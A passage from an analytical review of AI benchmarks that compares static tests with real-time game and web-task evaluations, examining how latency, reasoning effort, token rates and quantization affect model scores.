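Leaked test items raise some models' scores but not others'. Momentè and colleagues cite evidence that leakage may have inflated results on MMLU and GSM8K, whose questions are widely available online. They expect leakage to affect games less, because training data can't cover every possible sequence of moves. That is plausible for Tetris but not for games with a fixed script. Across 11 models, *LMGAME-BENCH* found a correlation of 0.77 between the score in Ace Attorney and how closely a model could reproduce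 the game's published dialogue.

For six of those models, the correlation was 0.87, and it fell to 0.62 after the researchers renamed the characters, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning. The paper concludes that the correlation disappeared. With only six models, 0.62 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but that isn't evidence that the true correlation is zero.

Newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, which makes unrelated tests appear to agree. Most of the problems above have the opposite effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Two tests that each had that correlation, and nothing else in common, would still correlate with each other at 0.49.

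An invented example shows how a high correlation can mislead. Three old models score 20, 25 and 30 on a static test and 15, 12 and 10 on a game. Three new ones score 70, 75 and 80 on the static test and 60, 57 and 55 on the game. Pearson's *r* over all six is 0.97, yet within each generation the static test ranks the models in the reverse of their order on the game. People choosing a model usually compare current ones, so they need the order within a generation.

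### Two models with the same index

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools. In October 2026 the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on average and were also within a few points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

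A month later, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and did not find the same agreement. The two models roughly tied on the index, but on the study's tasks Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65%. None of the six models in the study met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

A 17-point gap between models with equal index scores is large, but it comes from few tasks. If there were again 11, a single task on which one model scored full marks and the other scored nothing would account for nine points. The tasks also represent one small organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software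 engineering. Two tests of realistic work, published within ten days of each other, therefore disagree about which model is better. The index may have missed something that only realistic work reveals, but the ranking clearly also depends on which work is tested.

### What static tests do well

Static tests are far cheaper than interactive ones. Song and colleagues estimate that one task from SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test, costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one question from HumanEval, a static test, costs $0.004. A full run would cost about $595 for SWE-bench Verified and $0.66 for HumanEval. SWE-bench Verified also needs a working copy of each software project, whereas HumanEval needs only access to the model. Developers can therefore run static tests every day during training, including on base models that can't yet carry out a task from start to finish.

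Static benchmarks are easier to repeat, because every model gets the same questions. In a game, two models that choose different first moves face different problems from then on, so some of the difference in their scores comes from the positions they happened to reach.

A static test can isolate one skill. If a written question describes a Sokoban board and asks for the next move, a wrong answer can't come from misreading a screen or forgetting a plan. Momentè and colleagues use their narrow tests this way, which is useful even when the overall static score predicts an interactive score poorly.

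### Games that wait

Almost none of this evidence concerns time pressure. Sokoban, 2048, Candy Crush and the dialogue games are turn-based. Tetris and Super Mario Bros. normally keep moving, but *LMGAME-BENCH* sends the model one game state and receives one action in return, so the game in effect waits while the model thinks. The agentic benchmarks in the other studies likewise test whether a model can finish a task that doesn't change while it thinks. In the break-even example's terms, these correlations compare static scores with the quality *q* and contain no information about the latency *L*.

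Static and interactive tests may agree more when neither has a time limit. Long reasoning carries no penalty in a written examination or a paused game, so a model that reasons at length can gain on both. The two best models in *LMGAME-BENCH*, o3 and o1, are both reasoning models from OpenAI. In an ordinary game of Tetris, the piece keeps falling while the player thinks. With the game paused and the harness in use, o3 scored 42, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored about 14.

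## The same tasks with the clock stopped and running

Testing the same model on the same tasks, with the clock paused and with it running, measures the effect of time pressure more directly than correlating scores from two tests across models. Those correlations mix the effect of time pressure with every other difference between the tests. Researchers tried the direct comparison on a small scale in 2025, and larger comparisons followed in 2026.

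### Fifty tasks and three clocks

Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench provides the most detailed comparison. It has 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and 20 games, including Snake and the board game Gomoku. Once per simulated second, the model can receive a screenshot and a list of the buttons and regions it can act on. It replies with a single action, such as a click or a key press. If the reply contains no valid action, the harness waits.

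Tang and colleagues tested 12 models in real time, three times each, and ran nine of them at both low and high reasoning effort. Seven were ordinary language models, two were decision models, and three were *streaming models*, which take in continuous input and are built to respond quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best single run, solving 44% of tasks, and the best pass^3, at 36%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came next, averaging 27% at low effort. No other model averaged more than 18%.

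Speed alone doesn't explain this order. GPT-6 Astra took between three and four seconds per reply, while the decision model Jev took less than half a second and scored 12%. Jev's score is low partly because it can't read screenshots and so played none of the games. The reported percentages are consistent only if those games were counted as failures. On the web tasks it attempted, Jev passed 18 times out of 90, or 20%, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra at high effort.

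Tang and colleagues repeated the tasks for six of the models on the paused clock, where the world advances by one second after each action, and on the token clock, normally at 64 tokens a second. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, the model that performs best in real time.

### Dividing the loss between thinking and serving

At high effort, two of the six models solved the same share of tasks while the world waited for them, and both lost most of it when the world moved:

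| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token, at 64 tokens a second | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | 14% | 24% |

The table does not necessarily show how much of each model's loss comes from thinking and how much from serving. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, loses 56 points between the paused clock and the wall clock. It loses 40 when generating tokens takes time at a fixed rate, and the other 16 when real servers replace that rate. If the first drop is attributed to thinking and the second to serving, thinking accounts for 71% of the loss and serving for 29%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the shares are 78% and 22%.

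In total, Claude Opus 5 lost 28 of 50 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 23, which is far too large a loss to be chance. How that loss divides between the clocks is much less certain, because with one run of 50 tasks on each clock, Gemini's 10-point drop from the token clock to the wall clock is about as large as the standard error.

A bigger problem is that the division depends on the rate of 64 tokens a second, which Tang and colleagues chose. They also tried half and double that rate at low effort. The wall-clock column below gives the first of the three runs, the one they used in the comparison.

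| Model, low effort | 32 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s | 128 tokens/s | Paused | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4% | 2% | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 16% |

Claude Opus 5 scores 44 points lower on these tasks when the clock runs in real time than when it is paused. Thinking would account for 73% of that loss at 32 tokens a second, 41% at 64, and only 14% at 128. All three calculations use the same model and tasks.

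The token clock also leaves out some delays and may exaggerate others. It does not count time spent on the network, in the server's queue or reading the prompt, which can contain about twenty screenshots. But it can count more time for writing than a real server would take. In one Gomoku game on the wall clock, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds, or about 120 a second. The token clock would have counted 23.5 seconds for that reply. These differences partly cancel out, so the gap between a model's token-clock and wall-clock scores reflects only their net effect.

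A safer conclusion is that performance can drop a lot even without slow servers. When the clock advanced by a fixed one sixty-fourth of a second for each token, both models failed more than half of the tasks they could solve with the clock paused.

### Effort and token rate

With the clock paused, all six models did better at high effort than at low. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58% and Claude Opus 5 from 62% to 70%. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 54% to 34%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rose from 24% to 36%. Only Gemini's change is about twice its standard error, so the changes for Claude and Kimi may be partly chance.

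The wall-clock results are more reliable because they cover three runs. Of the nine models that Tang and colleagues tested at both settings, six did worse at high effort, by between 2.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, did better by only one or two passes out of 150. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live averaged 10.7% at high effort and 13.3% at low over the three runs, although one of the published examples uses only the first run, in which it scored 8% at high effort and 6% at low.

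These results fit the theory that extra thinking helps only while it improves a decision faster than the delay makes it worse. They don't show how much thinking is best, because two settings are too few to find the optimum, and "low" and "high" mean different numbers of tokens for different models.

Scores generally rose with the token rate, but the pattern varied by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed at low effort, presumably because its replies were short enough to arrive in time even at 32 tokens a second. Kimi K3's score jumped from 24% to 58% when the rate doubled from 64 to 128, which suggests that many of its replies had been just missing a deadline, rather than becoming gradually less useful with delay. Even when tokens took no time, the six models failed between 38% and 84% of the tasks at low effort, so much of the difficulty has nothing to do with how long they think.

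### Streaming models

Streaming models rank higher on the wall clock than on the token clock, according to Tang and colleagues. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 ranked third of the six models on the wall clock and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live tied for fourth, but on the token clock they ranked fifth and sixth. The proposed explanation is that their servers are fast, and counting a fixed time per token removes that advantage.

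This is plausible for GPT-Realtime-2, which averaged 2.2 seconds per reply at high effort, faster than the four ordinary models. It doesn't hold for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which took 4.3 seconds and was slower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wall-clock ranks also depend on very few tasks, because only three tasks separated third place from sixth.

The paused scores suggest a simpler explanation. At low effort, the two streaming models solved only 16% and 22% of the tasks when time didn't count, so their scores had little room to fall on any clock. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 16% on both the paused clock and the wall clock. The stronger models' scores fell towards that level when the clock ran, which made GPT-Realtime-2's rank look better even though its score hadn't improved.

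The fairer clock for ranking models depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a model for a live service will want to count server speed, but a researcher testing whether a model decides well with little deliberation will want to exclude it.

### People on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and had five of them attempt each task with a mouse and keyboard. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, and the instructions stayed on the screen.

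In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. But on the web tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds, which helps explain why people did better in the games.

The web result is harder to interpret. People succeeded in only 11 of 150 attempts even though they act several times faster than any agent, so reaction speed can't explain why these tasks are hard. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from domain knowledge and from absorbing detailed instructions quickly, while people need time to understand unfamiliar rules. In one task, for example, the user must close bookings for cancelled cruises while orders continue to change. Someone who does that job every day might do much better than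 a stranger who sees the interface once.

However, the designers meant the tasks to be feasible for humans, and a success rate of 7.3% is weak evidence that they are. Perhaps the instructions were too long, the success criteria too strict, or the participants not motivated enough to work out the rules. Agents also received a list of everything they could click on. Repeating the human study with the clock paused would help separate these explanations. If people still failed, the web tasks would mostly measure how well someone follows complicated instructions, with time pressure as a secondary difficulty.

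The averages over all 50 tasks therefore combine two different tests, games and web tasks. Weighted by attempts, people passed about 33% and GPT-6 Astra about 43%, although people were more than twice as good at the games. People would probably have come out ahead on a set with 30 games and 20 web tasks.

### What caused the failures

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review each run to find out why models fail when the clock is running. GPT-6 Astra received the task, the screenshots, the tested model's recorded reasoning and the timing of its actions, and labelled failures with one main cause from a fixed list. It labelled 2,326 failed runs and left another 227 unlabelled because the evidence was insufficient or contradictory.

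The judge put 41.0% of the labelled failures down to one of three timing problems:

- Models thought for too long in 19.0% of failures. In the Gomoku game mentioned above, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it went on checking coordinates until the time had run out.
- In 13.0%, models acted when they should have waited, or waited when they should have acted. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road with safe pavement to the right, waited one second and crashed.
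- In 9.0%, they missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol had closed two cancelled cruises when an order update reopened one of them. Six seconds later it received a screen that showed this, but it moved on and left the cruise open for booking.

Unfinished runs made up another 20.6% and mouse or keyboard errors 15.8%. The rest were mainly faulty reasoning and misunderstandings of the task or screen.

The 41.0% figure does not measure the share of failures that a faster model would have avoided, because a model can also overlook an update or wait at the wrong moment with the clock paused. But the "unfinished" category includes runs in which slow servers used up the time. The share is 19.0% if only overthinking counts as a result of slowness, and 61.6% if all three timing problems and every unfinished run count.

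Assigning one cause per run also hides cases where several causes combine. If a model thinks for eight seconds and then clicks a button that has moved, the cause could be the delay, the outdated view or the click. The judge had to choose the cause with the most direct support, which may favour errors that leave a clear trace in the log. Automatic checks ensured that each label came from the list and came with evidence from the right run, but not that the label was correct. The judge was also one of the models in the test, although it didn't see which model had produced a run.

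Comparing the two clocks gives a better estimate and doesn't require a judge. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 failed 43 of the 50 tasks on the wall clock and solved 35 on the paused clock. At least 28 of its 43 failures, or 65%, must therefore be on tasks that it solved on the paused clock. Luck can't account for many of them, because even with three attempts on the wall clock it solved only ten different tasks. The corresponding minimum is 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how much the clock mattered, but they don't show which mistakes the models made.

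### Six games in which the ranking reverses

Tang and colleagues recorded large losses, whereas Pan et al. found a clear reversal with RealtimeBench. They tested two models, Jev and the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol at medium effort, on ten tasks in each of six games. The seeds, instructions and legal actions were the same under every clock setting. The models received text descriptions of the game, so misreading the screen could not affect their scores. Each score is a percentage of the game's reference target.

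| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (obstacle running) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

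GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six games when they are paused, and Jev wins all six when they run. Jev makes worse decisions than GPT-6.1-sol in those five games when both models have unlimited time, so better decisions can't explain why it wins them when they run.

We can also test the formula *q* · exp(−*L*/*T*) from the break-even example against the average scores, using each model's paused score for *q*. GPT-6.1-sol keeps 3.4% of its paused score at a latency of 19 seconds, which implies that opportunities last about 5.6 seconds on average. Jev, with a latency of half a second, should then keep 91% of its paused score, but it keeps 48%, so a single exponential can't describe both models. One reason may be that a game is a long series of decisions and one late turn can end it, so even short delays do more damage than the formula predicts.

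Another reason is that GPT-6.1-sol's scores could not fall any further. Its score of 0.12 in Snake corresponds to one piece of food in ten games, and four other models scored the same. When Pan and colleagues ran the games at 1.5 times normal speed, its scores in Snake, Tetris, Temple and Bird didn't change. These are probably the points that a player collects by doing almost nothing. Jev's scores were high enough to drop, and its average fell from 13.5 at normal speed to 10.9 at 1.5 times the speed and 6.6 at double speed.

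The exception is Bird, where Jev does as well when the game is running as when it is paused, probably because the bird keeps following its last schedule of flaps. But Jev's score is low in both cases, so a delay could not have lowered it much.

Pan and colleagues tested 11 other models only with the games running, and none of the 13 averaged more than 16.62. The ten decision models all averaged less than a second per reply, yet their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The two best were also among the slower ones. StartLux 27B, with 27 billion parameters, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62, while the smaller JevK5 4B took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. Once a model is fast enough to take part, the quality of its decisions matters again. (Instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote between games also raised Jev's score considerably.)

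The reversal depends on one reasoning model at one effort setting. At a lower setting, the same model might have scored lower with the game paused and higher with it running. The comparison shows that a model that plays better with the game paused can lose to a faster model when the game is running, but not that reasoning models in general can't play these games.

### Late moves and fewer moves

A running clock hurts a slow model because the model acts on outdated information and acts less often. In Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench, a model can make up to 300 decisions in a five-minute task with the clock paused, but fewer than 60 with the clock running if it takes 5.2 seconds per reply. Comparing the paused and running scores doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

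*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 newly built 3D games, measured the number of actions as well as the score. In its timed version, the game pauses while the model computes, then runs for the computing time that the model's server reports before applying the action. The delay therefore includes the model's computing time but not network delay. The timed version covered only four models, because the timings available for the others included queues, retries and network delay.

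Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the paused score followed by the timed one:

| Game | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonsterShoot | 0.46 → 0.06 | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| SoloCraft | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| SharedFloor | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| LastStand | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.25 |

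In SoloCraft, the player collects, prepares and delivers goods before time runs out. GPT-5.5, the slowest of the four models, took 43 actions per game with the clock stopped and 8 with it running. Its decisions were as good as before, earning 0.0059 points per action with the clock stopped and 0.0065 with it running. Its score fell by 80% because it took 81% fewer actions. GPT-5.4, the fastest, still took 28 actions with the clock running and lost about half of its score.

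Lin and colleagues also attribute the losses in SharedFloor, in which two copies of a model fill orders together, to the smaller number of actions. That explanation is less complete here, because the score per action also fell by about half for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Delay may make it harder for two players to coordinate, or the scores may be too close to zero to give a stable ratio.

In MonsterShoot, the player aims at moving enemies, so a late shot misses. GPT-5.5 ranked first with the clock stopped and last with it running. Pan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a different game with different models.

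In LastStand, two models did better with a delay. The player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away. Standing still until the tile underfoot turns red is close to the best strategy, and a slow model has fewer chances to walk into a gap. Standing still, the default action, was therefore better than many of the moves the models chose. With five games per model, the two gains are only about twice their standard errors, and GPT-5.5's apparent loss is well within the range of chance. But the explanation is plausible, and it means a model can score well with the clock running simply because it rarely acts.

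### Comparisons too small or too hard

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, a benchmark of 12 commercial video games, made one of the earliest checks of this kind. They normally pause the strategy game StarCraft II while the model thinks. For the check they let it run, with three models playing against the game's built-in opponents:

| Model | Time per step | Hard, paused | Hard, running | Easy, paused | Easy, running |
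|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At the hard level, every model lost every game once the clock ran. The easy level is more informative because the models' scores were identical with the clock stopped but differed with it running. GPT-4o won despite taking 27 seconds per step, longer than GPT-4o-mini. Evidently, a very slow model can still beat a weak enough opponent, and the fastest model won't necessarily win.

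This evidence is limited. The spread of scores in Park and colleagues' main StarCraft results is consistent with about four games per model, so one or two lucky games would change the overall result. The latencies also include several model calls per step, since the agent reflects on its last action and makes a plan before acting.

Pausing the game appears to roughly triple the best score in *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025). The full benchmark consists of ten games from the 1990s that run in real time, and the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of it. The best score was 1.6% on the Lite version, which pauses the game while the model produces its next action.

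But the two versions contain different games. Only three of the ten test games, Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land and a Zelda game, are also in Lite. In the real-time version, both leading models reached one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, and scored nothing in any other. Their average score is 0.48% over all ten games but 1.6% over the three shared games, the same as the best paused score. The apparent benefit of pausing therefore probably comes from averaging over fewer games.

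Zhang and colleagues observed that the game had often changed substantially by the time a model replied. Their scores can't show how much this delay hurt performance, because models that barely get past the opening screen with the game paused already score too low to drop much when it runs. *VideoGameBench* was also run when the leading models were much weaker, and with one run per game, the result can depend on whether a model reaches a single checkpoint.

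Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built both versions of a much larger test, *GameWorld*, which has 34 browser games and 170 tasks. The games pause during inference in the main version and keep running in GameWorld-RT. They conclude that real-time play is a distinct challenge because the speed of reasoning, its correctness and the timing of actions all affect one another. Pan and colleagues count GameWorld's paused control as only partial, so the test adds little to the paired evidence.

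Small drops in score under time pressure are also hard to interpret in newer tests. A model may cope well with the pressure, or it may have been unable to do the task in the first place, and readers need its score with the clock stopped to tell which. In *ROAR* (2026), a set of multiplayer shooting games, the two best of five models lost about half of their average score when play changed from turn-based to real-time. The other three lost almost nothing because they had scored 0.13 or less in turn-based play.

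### How well the paused order predicts the running order

Comparing a model's performance on the same tasks with the clock stopped and running tests the effect of time pressure more specifically than correlating results from static benchmarks and games. The harness, tasks and model stay the same, so a large drop in performance must come from the clock or something that changes with it. The prompt is one such change, because Tang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both give the model different timing information on each clock. A model may think less when it reads that time is passing, which would make the drop smaller.

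None of these studies compares its models' scores with their scores on a static benchmark such as a mathematics test. A static score can predict how a model will do in real time only if it remains predictive when the task changes from fixed questions to a paused world, and again when that world starts running.

The six models in Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench allow a rough estimate for that later step. At low effort, Kendall's τ between the paused scores and the first wall-clock run is 0.53, but it falls to 0.13 when all three wall-clock runs are averaged. Most of the models scored between 13% and 18% on average, so one or two tasks can change their order. Six models are too few to tell whether the true correlation is moderate or close to zero. Pan and colleagues' two models swap places, but they were an extreme pair whose latencies differ by a factor of 36.

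Testing more reasoning models with the clock both stopped and running would help, especially strong models at several effort settings. With the clock running, GPT-6 Astra did far better than the six models tested both ways, and its score barely depended on effort. Testing it with the clock stopped as well could show whether it leads by as much there or loses less than the others when the clock starts.

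Wall-clock results also depend on the servers running the model and the month of the test. Tang and colleagues reached some models through the developer's own service and others through an intermediary, OpenRouter. Faster hardware could change the ranking without any change to the models. On the token clock at low effort, Kimi K3 scored 24% at 64 tokens a second, which placed it fourth of six. At 128 tokens a second it scored 58%, which would have put it first if the other models had stayed at 64.

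## Experiments that vary speed, thinking time and knowledge of the clock

Comparing a paused game with a running one tests only two conditions. Other experiments change one factor in several steps, either the speed of the game, the speed of the model, or what the model knows about the time. They can show where performance starts to fall and sometimes why.

### Speeding up the game

Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the test by Wen and colleagues, has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the food disappears after a while. In Overcooked, the player and a scripted partner make soup. The researchers can make a game harder without changing its speed, by lengthening the route across the road, adding obstacles for the snake or extending the kitchen counter. They can also change the speed alone, by advancing the game one step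 for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens.

The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. The planning agent uses the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and returns a list of moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. Each agent played 32 times at each setting, with four attempts at each of eight versions of the game. These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty:

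| Tokens per step | Reactive (V3) | Planning (R1) | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent's score does not change with speed because its replies are limited to 4,000 tokens and always arrive in time. The planning agent scores far higher than the reactive agent at 16,000 tokens per step and far lower at 8,000, with the same games and instructions at both speeds.

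The planning agent's score also falls more abruptly than the exponential formula from the break-even example predicts. A curve fitted to its first two scores predicts about 0.54 at 8,000 tokens and 0.26 at 4,000, but the actual scores were 0.11 and 0.05. This drop looks more like the effect of a deadline, which a plan either meets or misses.

Greater difficulty has the opposite effect on the two agents' ranking and favors AgileThinker. With the speed fixed at 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average falls from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one, while AgileThinker's falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Quick answers are enough for an easy game but not for one where a move can lead to a trap several steps later.

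In the shooting games of *ROAR*, agents also played worse at shorter time intervals, hitting their targets less often and getting hit more.

### Running a fast and a slow model together

In AgileThinker, R1 reasons continuously. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the current board and whatever R1 has written so far, and must choose a move before the step ends.

One Snake position shows why this helps. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and was trapped three moves later. The planning agent identified the trap, but its plan was based on the board from two steps earlier and sent the snake into a wall. In AgileThinker, V3 had both the current board and R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap, and it moved towards safer food.

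The division of time between V3 and R1 matters. With only 500 tokens, V3 couldn't use R1's notes. If its share was too large, V3 finished early and waited while R1 produced more reasoning that V3 could no longer read before moving. In an 8,000-token step, the best share for V3 was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. These shares were close to the most V3 would write without a limit.

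Running two models at once also takes more computing power, which could explain the higher scores. To check, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns, so that together they generated tokens no faster than a single model. AgileThinker's average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so most of its advantage comes from combining the models.

The paper describes AgileThinker as consistently better than either agent alone, but its own tables include exceptions. In Snake, R1 alone scored 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83 at 32,000 tokens per step, and V3 alone scored 0.48 to AgileThinker's 0.42 at 4,000. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both roles on the hard level, the reactive agent beat AgileThinker in two of the three games at 4,000 tokens. The combination helps most at intermediate speeds. In a slow game the planner has enough time to manage alone, and in a very fast one its notes may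 arrive too late to be worth the time the reactive model spends on them.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A simpler approach, *budget forcing*, stops a model's reasoning after a set number of tokens and prompts it for an answer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01 on the medium level, compared with V3's 0.39. R1 made useful moves mainly when it finished reasoning within the limit, and when it was cut off it usually produced no move. In Dean and Boddy's terms, it remained a one-shot procedure rather than an anytime algorithm.

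The result depends on the token limit, however. With 8,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.29, mostly because it scored 0.66 in Overcooked. It still scored zero in Freeway.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a built-in setting for its thinking-token budget. In Freeway, it scored 0.93 with a budget of 32,000 tokens, zero with 4,000, and 0.12 with thinking switched off. It often exceeded its budget, so the setting could not guarantee an answer on time.

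Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program during the game. Once written, the program can choose each move from the current board almost instantly. This worked well in Freeway, where a simple search through the possible routes finds the best one. At 8,000 tokens per step, the programs scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 when R1 wrote a list of moves. But writing a program takes time, and the score fell to 0.35 at 4,000 tokens per step.

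The programs did poorly in Snake, scoring at most 0.23 on the medium level. One published example looked only five moves ahead. In Overcooked, when every pot was full, one program left the cook holding an onion instead of having the cook put it down and serve the soup that was ready. Successive programs also ranked jobs differently, so the cook could keep switching between two jobs without finishing either.

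All these scores come from a token clock. To check them, the researchers ran the agents on a wall clock with six-minute steps, each equivalent to about 8,000 tokens. On the wall clock, V3 averaged 0.39, R1 0.05 and AgileThinker 0.74, close to their token-clock averages of 0.39, 0.11 and 0.77.

Total running time was also almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens, apart from a fixed delay (*R*² = 0.9986). But that figure describes whole games, in which the delays of individual replies average out. In a game of 100 six-minute steps, a reply that arrives a second late hardly matters, whereas in Pan and colleagues' version of Snake, a one-second delay could kill the snake. The result therefore supports using a token clock for slow games but provides little evidence about fast ones.

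### Speeding up the model

Kang and colleagues varied the model's speed while keeping the game's speed fixed. A model consists largely of stored numbers, and using fewer bits for each number lets a computer process them faster but makes them less exact. Using 8 bits instead of 16 loses almost no quality, while using 4 can make a model much worse.

Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits only in the layers that tolerate it best. It runs each layer on the same text at both 16 and 4 bits and calculates the relative error:

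ε = ‖*A*₁₆ − *A*₄‖ / ‖*A*₁₆‖

*A*₁₆ and *A*₄ are the layer's outputs at the two precisions, and the bars denote the size of a list of numbers. FPX converts a chosen share of the layers to 4 bits, starting with those with the smallest error, and keeps the rest at 8 bits. Converting more layers makes the model faster but less accurate.

The researchers tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Each compressed version played against the 16-bit original, which took 349 milliseconds per reply. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter model in HFTBench, a simulation of high-frequency share trading.

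| Layers at 4 bits | Street Fighter: latency | Win rate | Trading: latency | Daily return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 222 ms | 72.5% | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% | – | – |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% | 558 ms | 0.00% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0.0% | 503 ms | 0.00% |

Both columns of results rise and then fall. In Street Fighter, a character needs about 200 milliseconds to act, so the game accepts only about five actions a second. Compressing a model further once it replies in under 200 milliseconds gains nothing and continues to damage its decisions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.85 at 222 milliseconds to 17.42 at 178. The collapse at the fast end therefore comes from the damage to the model, not from the speed itself.

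The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Out of 40 matches per pairing, the best version won 32 and the one without any 4-bit layers won 29. The standard error near 80% is about 6 percentage points, so a difference of three matches could easily be luck, but the fall from 32 wins to 5 is too large to be explained that way.

The first row gives the clearest evidence that speed matters. That version, which stores everything in 8 bits, beat the 16-bit original in 29 of 40 matches. Two equally good players would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The two versions make decisions of almost the same quality, so the advantage must come mostly from replying in 222 milliseconds instead of 349.

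The trading simulation replays historical prices second by second and asks the model for a decision when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds a threshold. Faster agents get better prices, and their advantage shrinks linearly as reply time grows. The designers thus set the value of speed in advance, and the results show how much accuracy a model can give up for faster replies.

The peak at 713 milliseconds is weaker evidence than the peak in Street Fighter, because the test used only two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.94% at 8 bits but only 7.25% after slight compression, although its replies came just 8 milliseconds sooner. If such a small change can move the return by almost six points, the 3.4-point difference that forms the peak may also be due to chance.

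The same model's results show that fast replies don't make up for poor decisions. At 16 bits it replied in less than half the time of the 14-billion-parameter model (619 milliseconds against 1,302), but it lost 3.28% while the larger model earned 17.20%. In Street Fighter, by contrast, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

### How well models judge elapsed time

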